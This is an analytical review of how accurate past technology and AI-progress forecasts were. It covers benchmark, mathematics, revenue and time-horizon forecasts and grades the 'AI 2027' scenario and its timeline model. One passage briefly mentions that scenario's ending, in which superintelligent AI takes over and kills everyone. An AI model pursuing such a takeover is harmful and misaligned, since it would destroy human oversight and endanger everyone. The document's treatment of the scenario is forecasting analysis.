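### Scoring hits and misses together

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Researchers have since scored every forecast on the list.

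Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with backgrounds in science and industry to rate each forecast on the list from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, lists the forecasts with the best and worst ratings. The judges rated the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts received at home well, and rated human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives worst.

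A 45% hit rate on such a list is respectable, but Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true, though he concedes the wording is ambiguous. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance, their average Brier score was about 0.45. They would have scored a better 0.25 by giving each one a 50% chance.

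Older forecasts did about as well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy. Forecasts of change were about as accurate as forecasts that things would stay the same, so a listener would have gained nothing by discounting every forecast of change.

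The writer Holden Karnofsky wanted to know whether people could foresee technology decades ahead, partly because he thinks AI could make this the most important century in history. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score forecasts by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction, but not their stories. Karnofsky reports the results for forecasts made at least 30 years ahead in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The percentages below leave out forecasts that Arb considered ambiguous or near misses.

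| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | All forecasts | Technology only | Difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

"Difficult" forecasts were those that went beyond the trend of the time, had no trend to follow, or were unusually detailed. These criteria are close to what makes a forecast extreme. Across the three writers, 25 of 62 difficult forecasts (40%) came true, compared with 45% of their other forecasts. Asimov and Clarke together were right on 24 of 45 difficult forecasts, while Heinlein was right on 1 of 17. Knowing who made a forecast would therefore have been more informative than knowing how bold it was.

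The 40% figure may well be too high. Most of the forecasts had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average time span from the same author's dated forecasts. The scorers also judged difficulty decades later, when they already knew what had happened.

### How much depends on the judge

Luu thinks Arb and Karnofsky graded too leniently. He counts a near miss as a miss, and objects that Arb marked a passage as correct when it only asked how computers might affect professional sport. Treating every ambiguous forecast and near miss as wrong would lower the three writers' scores to 35%, 40% and 28%. Luu scored well-known futurists far lower, at 10% for the best of those he could score and 7% for Kurzweil. He accepts that the science-fiction writers did better.

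The 7% comes from a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited the same list as evidence that Kurzweil was 86% accurate. Heinlein's forecasts are similarly disputed. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, calls them bold and accurate on the whole, and says an earlier critic, Justin Rye, found them laughable. Arb at first gave Heinlein credit for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, citing autopilots and a military command plane, but withdrew it after a reader objected.

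More careful judges can't fully solve this problem, because many of the forecasts are too vague. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which can't be scored without deciding what "reliable" means. It also cites a 1972 forecast that is easier to check, that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which was about 10 parts per million too high. Muehlhauser also found that old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, and that hardly anyone had recorded what other informed people expected at the time, so we have nothing to compare a hit rate of 45% with.

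### Computing, trends and timing

In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Chips were getting steadily cheaper, which made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute to it, and this kept the trend going.

The economist John Kay (1998) suggests a less flattering explanation in *The future is not what it used to be*. Kahn and Wiener expected rapid change almost everywhere, in materials, transport and medicine as well as electronics. Only electronics changed faster than its past record suggested. Forecasters who are optimistic about everything will look good in whichever field grows fastest, even if they have no special insight into it. The two explanations are compatible, but Kay's gives less reason to trust the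 next bold forecast about computers.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a larger study, compared forecasts by method as well as field. Of the nine characteristics it tested, only the method and the time span had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots also did better, though the data did not show why. Forecasters overestimated how long a development would take as often as they underestimated it, so there is no general rule that technology arrives later than forecast.

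The study grew out of a project for the US Defense Department, described in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). By 2012 the project's analysts had extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against later evidence. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess, but Muehlhauser doesn't find the project's version of random guessing convincing. The analysts also could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

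Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on expert opinion included the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were more accurate about timing. Simon and Newell fit this pattern. Their knowledge of computers helped them foresee what programs might one day do, but was little help in predicting the date. A listener in 1957 could reasonably have accepted that a computer would someday win at chess while doubting that it would happen by 1967.

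A trend is useful for forecasting only if the forecaster has measured it correctly and understands what drives it. Moore measured the quantity he was forecasting, knew why it was growing, and looked ten years ahead. Kurzweil rounded up a slow, nearly straight trend and assumed it would accelerate. Luu adds that many futurists around 2000 took Moore's Law to mean that everything about computers would keep doubling, even though undergraduate courses already taught that gains in processor speed would be hard to sustain. Solar power had a measured trend and a known reason for falling costs, so a 2010 forecast of rapid solar growth resembled Moore's forecast more than Kurzweil's.

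## How far did mainstream forecasts of AI progress miss?

Since 2021 most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, programming and exam questions, in some cases by decades. They also underestimated how much money AI companies would earn. But they came close on several tests, and they overestimated some of AI's wider effects, such as how much the public would worry about it. The forecasters were AI researchers, superforecasters, members of the public and users of forecasting websites.

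### Early surprises

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict how AI systems would score on four standard tests, or benchmarks. One of these, MATH, consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. By June 2022 the best score was 50.3%, about the level the forecasters had expected three years later.

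The forecasters did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of recognising images altered to fool the system. They expected 70.4%, and the best system reached 66.6%. Four benchmarks over one year are too few to show a general tendency. The large error on MATH also came from a single model, which Google had trained on mathematical and scientific text.

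### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included the Olympiad question discussed earlier, provides better evidence because it covered many more subjects. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

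| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss them all.

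The same superforecasters and experts also overestimated progress on green hydrogen, but their forecasts for machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air were even further off. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. They would have been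 little help with the Olympiad, where there was no series of past AI results to extend.

People who were more accurate on these short-run questions did not differ consistently from less accurate people in their views about long-term risks, so the results are little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

### When would AI solve a great mathematical problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved questions as the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Several groups forecast when AI would solve another.

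The longest-running forecasts come from a series of surveys of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the same researcher led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that respondents in the 2023 round thought AI was 27 years from solving a famous open problem like those on the Clay list, or around 2050. They thought AI was 22 years from proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

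The next round, in December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents. Their median date for a Millennium-type problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That was about four years later than the median from little more than a year before, although different people may have answered each time.

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the probability rises evenly between 2030 and 2040, it reaches 50% in about 2037. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. Of the 339 on the panel, a quarter gave more than 81% for 2040 and another quarter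 gave less than 30% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium problem about how prime numbers are distributed. In July 2026, the pooled forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit forecasts, was that someone would settle it in the 2040s. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). By mid-November, the Metaculus forecast had moved to 2035.

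AI then solved two of these problems in three months. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Instead of a conventional paper, he published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

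### Comparing the mathematics forecasts

The forecasts are hard to rank because the questions differed in what had to happen.

| Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast | Did it happen in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 | Yes |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 60% by 2040 | Yes |
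| Metaculus, November 2026 | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median 2035 | Yes |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | An AI working independently solves a Millennium problem, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 | Not yet |

The AI researchers' forecast was about 28 years too late. LEAP's question described an easier achievement, because AI only had to assist, but its experts still thought it unlikely before the 2030s. Their 10% for 2027 gets a log score of 2.3, slightly better than the 2.45 for the 2022 tournament experts' Olympiad forecast. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most panelists, gave a lower probability, 7% by December 2027.

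The last row of the table comes from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The Riemann proof would probably not count because the question requires the AI to work independently. Konstantin Kakaes reports in *Quanta Magazine* that the proof came from months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). AI may soon meet the independence requirement, though. Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's method with OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

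A median date is also a poor guide to how surprised the forecasters should be. Their median for the question about independent AI was 2035, but they gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030, so they would find a solution in 2026 early but not very surprising.

Only 17 people had forecast on that question by June 2026, up from 14 in January 2025, when the Metaculus median was December 2033. The median was pushed back by two years while AI won gold at the Olympiad, but with so few forecasters, three new people could have caused this. Many users also don't return to update old forecasts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) therefore assumes that the real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

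Metaculus users did better on two related questions. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 people put the chance of an AI solution before July 2025 at 1%, and no AI solved one by then. In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which closed before the 2026 results, 182 people put the chance of a solution by humans or AI at 58%.

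Hardly anyone publicly forecast what happened in mathematics. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who did. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### A forecast of 0.05%, and a possible overcorrection

AI models' own forecasts of AI progress could also be far too low. Mowshowitz describes an exchange, posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

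A rough calculation shows how low this was. Suppose a proof is equally likely to arrive at any time, and has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years, as the Metaculus median implied. The chance that it arrives in a given 40-day period (nine years is 3,285 days) is:

1 − 0.5^(40/3285) ≈ 0.84%

This is 17 times Claude's forecast, and above the level that Claude called miscalibrated. Metaculus asked about a proof by anyone, which should be somewhat more likely than success by one particular effort. But the calculation uses a forecast that itself turned out to be much too slow. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about such a specific effort if it may already have succeeded.

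After the proof, some forecasts moved far in the other direction. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Within a week, the implied chance of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on a real-money prediction market.

This moves the odds from 1:19 to about even. To justify that, the Riemann proof would have to be about 19 times as likely if someone is going to settle P versus NP before 2028 as if nobody is. That would be a lot to infer from one proof, especially since AI had already solved hundreds of open problems in October.

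Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but he also thinks the earlier 5% was too low. He had not known the market existed, so the old price may have reflected a lack of attention more than a considered opinion. He objects most clearly to the market's 16% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026, only 37 days away, as too high. He finds the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. The problem is still open, so nobody can score these prices yet.

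### Programming and other tests

LEAP's forecasters also underestimated progress on difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

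The apparent error of five years is based on a test set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved only two more than those three. The forecast was still too low, but each problem moves the score by almost seven points, so the score is a poor measure of how many years the forecast was off.

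The result is clearer on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees the first rise and expects a score of 10% to increase only to 12% will be far too low. This resembles the error in the solar projections, where modellers kept adding a constant amount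 to something growing by a constant percentage.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of the software tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

LEAP surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the longest measured horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

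The panel's growth rate was reasonable by historical standards. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings. Horizons at 50% success had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which gives roughly 1.2 doublings over eight months. But the 1.5-hour starting point was already out of date when some panelists answered. The same growth from about 3 hours would have produced a forecast of nearly 7 hours.

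Superforecasters have usually expected slower AI progress than experts, but on a related question they expected faster progress. They predicted that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while experts predicted 2030 and the public predicted 2037.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra knew the subject well and had a good record, but she still had to revise a forecast. On January 14, 2026, she forecast the longest 50% horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40, in case progress had sped up.

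In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By March 5, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. To grow from 12 to 100 hours in ten months, the horizon would have to double about every three months, roughly twice the long-run pace.

Cotra's new number is itself a forecast, so we can't use it to measure how far off her January one was. The February estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that the organisation can build enough long tasks to measure the true horizon at the end of the year. If she is right,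 nobody will be able to score either forecast properly.

### Revenue

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score because customers paid it. At the turn of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed people on what the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, extended over a year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

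The survey gave forecasters an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion to start from, when the true level was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, concludes that the outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

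The next year's forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had already passed $100 billion by July. His own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year may be too high.

### Forecasts that were close or too high

The same AI Digest survey contains some of the best evidence that people can forecast AI well. Its 421 participants predicted scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025.

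| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
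| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The participants' forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Their forecasts were too high for one other benchmark and too low for two, with the largest error on Cybench. Some participants had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because such scores might suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks.

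But these forecasters had unusually high expectations of AI. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Most experts on LEAP would call that forecast extreme. The group's good benchmark forecasts therefore don't show that mainstream forecasters also did well.

Timing also helped the participants somewhat. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. Their forecasts were more than a year too slow, and the accuracy of the overall median depended on later respondents.

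An earlier tournament gives stronger evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI progress. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear outcomes by June 2023. Across these questions as a whole, he found no evidence that the pooled forecasts were biased towards predicting progress that was too fast or too slow.

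That result combines errors in both directions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts, such as those for technology companies' share prices, were slightly high, but chance could explain the difference. When a forecast was too high, it was usually much too high, with the outcome falling in the lowest tenth of the predicted range more often than between that tenth and the median.

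Prieto warns that some of these questions had little to do with AI. One set was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The pooled forecasts also did only slightly better than chance, so their lack of overall bias is less impressive.

AI researchers did well in their first survey too. In 2016, 352 of them forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after the release of ChatGPT, judged their overall picture of progress "just right". Despite this good record, a later survey in the same series produced the estimate of 2054 for a Millennium problem, a very large error on one of the hardest milestones.

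### Which questions people missed

Some of the apparent bias towards slow forecasts arises because we can find out that a forecast was too slow sooner than we can find out that it was too fast. If someone forecasts an event for 2035, it could happen any time before then and prove them too slow, but nobody can show that they were too fast until 2035. Similarly, AI can beat an end-of-2026 score forecast in May, but can't fall short of it until the year is over. The errors on Millennium problems, time horizons and 2026 revenue all showed up early this way, while some forecasts that will prove too fast haven't reached their deadlines yet.

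Forecasts whose deadlines have passed are a fairer test. Steinhardt's forecasters, participants in the 2022 tournament and people who answered the 2019 Metaculus questions all underestimated progress on most or all of the language and mathematics benchmarks they were asked about. Only the AI Digest group, which was unusually optimistic, erred in both directions. Mainstream forecasters, at least, therefore do tend to underestimate benchmark scores.

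Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders came closest to the truth but were slightly too optimistic. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. But the two groups showed no meaningful difference in accuracy across the tournament as a whole, and LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, so the difference between them matters less than the error they shared.

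Forecasters most underestimated progress on tasks where a computer or an answer key can check the result, such as mathematics and programming. They tended to overestimate changes that depend on the wider world, including public concern, research output and the growth of supercomputers. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Revenue is an exception, because it depends on millions of customers but still grew faster than almost anyone forecast. Someone who responded to the early surprises by expecting everything about AI to move faster would have forecast test scores and sales more accurately, but public opinion less accurately.

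## Did the boldest AI forecasters do better?

Several of the boldest forecasters predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than the consensus did, but they did much worse on politics and propaganda. Most of the well-known forecasts that AI would soon outdo or replace human workers did not come true by their deadlines. Some confident sceptics were also proved wrong, a few of them within months.

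### A 2021 story about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI. He wrote down what seemed most plausible for 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He expected the story to diverge from reality quickly. He also challenged anyone who later held its errors against him to produce a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

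In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the results of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts with him. The table compares some of those forecasts with what happened.

| Year in the story | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI companies earn enough to recoup training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars within about a year | Right. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion by the end of 2023 |
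| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Close. xAI's Grok-2 took about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | New factories begin to ease the chip shortage | Wrong. The shortage got worse |
| 2024 | Chatbots have already won most of their likely users, so growth slows | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the US controls began in 2022 |
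| 2024 | AI-run fake accounts boost much of the political content on social media | Mostly wrong, though hard to measure |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Happened in 2022, against people who didn't know they were playing an AI |
| 2025 | Developers focus on letting models work longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work, without speeding up world economic growth | Right so far |
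| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | Wrong so far |
| 2026 | The internet splits into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda | Wrong |

Kokotajlo also got the order of the main steps right. Models that predicted text became chatbots, then models that wrote notes to themselves before answering, then agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) working in teams. He told Collier that at each stage he had asked what the obvious next step was, and that he was partly lucky in getting the years right.

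Some of his errors came from neglecting costs and construction times. Companies planned many new chip factories, but most opened late. He imagined assistants playing video games because AI could already learn games, but he didn't work out that processing live images is expensive and would bring in little revenue.

Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and found 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were right, compared with seven of the 16 about 2024. Spicer rated the claims on the difficulty scale that Arb had applied to the science-fiction writers, and none of the wrong claims was rated easy. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and another judge would have marked some claims differently. For example, Spicer counts the claim that nobody would train a substantially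 bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive successes, but Collier says that companies did train some.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of the story, "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. Its writer, Scott Alexander, had just co-written a new scenario with Kokotajlo, so he had a reason to be generous. Spicer's 19 out of 35 is a fairer summary, and still a very good result for such specific claims.

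The story also seemed less extreme to insiders than to everyone else. Kokotajlo has recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought it was about right. Its success may therefore be as much a reason to listen to people close to the technology as a reason to make bold forecasts.

### AI 2027 and its pace

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and two others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI then kills everyone. The five writers considered this timing plausible, but none had 2027 as their median date.

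*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with reality and gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. The multiplier is 1 if reality exactly matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 if a change that takes six months in the scenario takes a year in reality.

The AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65%. The group sorted the predictions into categories, such as computing power, and averaged across the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But a footnote to the group's post explains that seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the group considers less informative than what AI can do. The group was grading its own predictions, but it chose a method that gave a lower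 score than counting them equally.

The multiplier can be turned into a date. The scenario begins in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence 33 months later. At 65% of that pace:

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

This moved the projected arrival of superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to mid-2030.

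The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, rather than to the scenario's 85%.

The estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Revenue and company valuations had grown quickly in the meantime. Todd notes that by September Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion. But the August grading also dropped older predictions, including some about mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. Part of the improvement may come from leaving out these failed predictions, which are still evidence after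 their dates have passed.

The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the forecast's multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research scored only 17%, one of the lowest scores, and argued that this was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start, and that the speed-up had grown at roughly the rate they expected, but from a lower level. This makes the 17% weaker evidence that they got the pace wrong, but it also means they misjudged how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote the scenario.

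At 75% of the forecast pace, events take a third longer than *AI 2027* predicted. *AI 2027* was still much closer than the surveys in which AI researchers expected a Millennium-type problem to remain unsolved until the 2050s. Its errors about government were larger. In the scenario, China has brought its AI companies together in one centralised project by mid-2026, but this has not happened.

### What critics of the timeline model got right

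The AI 2027 scenario came with a mathematical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

The model starts from METR's time horizons. At 80% reliability, AI could then do tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and the model assumed that this length would first double in 4.5 months. In one version, to which the authors gave a probability of about 40%, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

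4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length less than four years after the start. This date doesn't depend on the initial task length. When a Reddit user changed that length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though its median moved to 2035.

The alternative "exponential" version also accelerated, because it included a speed-up from AI helping with research. A graph that the authors had shared widely did not come from the model. Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and removed one of the arguments for acceleration. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding the errors, but they did not change their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

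A reply, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomes the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That objection is reasonable for a forecast of something new, but it doesn't excuse the graph, which readers were using to check whether new AI models were on schedule.

Progress since then has been faster than the simplest trend but slower than the faulty graph showed. In METR's original data, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives the current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. By February 2026, horizons had moved at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder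 arrived in March 2027.

The model's forecast was therefore roughly right for its first year, despite the curve's strange shape. This doesn't show that the shape is right, because the accelerating curve differs most from an ordinary exponential later on. titotal had drawn six curves that arguably fitted the data, to show how many forecasts were compatible with it. They put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never. One curve continued the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, and it has been fairly accurate so far, but titotal endorsed none of the six and offered no rival forecast. Readers of the critique had good reason to widen their range of dates but little reason to expect slow progress.

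The model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland moved this to 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

### Two disputes about mathematics

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also discussed whether AI would win Olympiad gold. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to improve fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, thought sudden jumps more likely. In early 2022, Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

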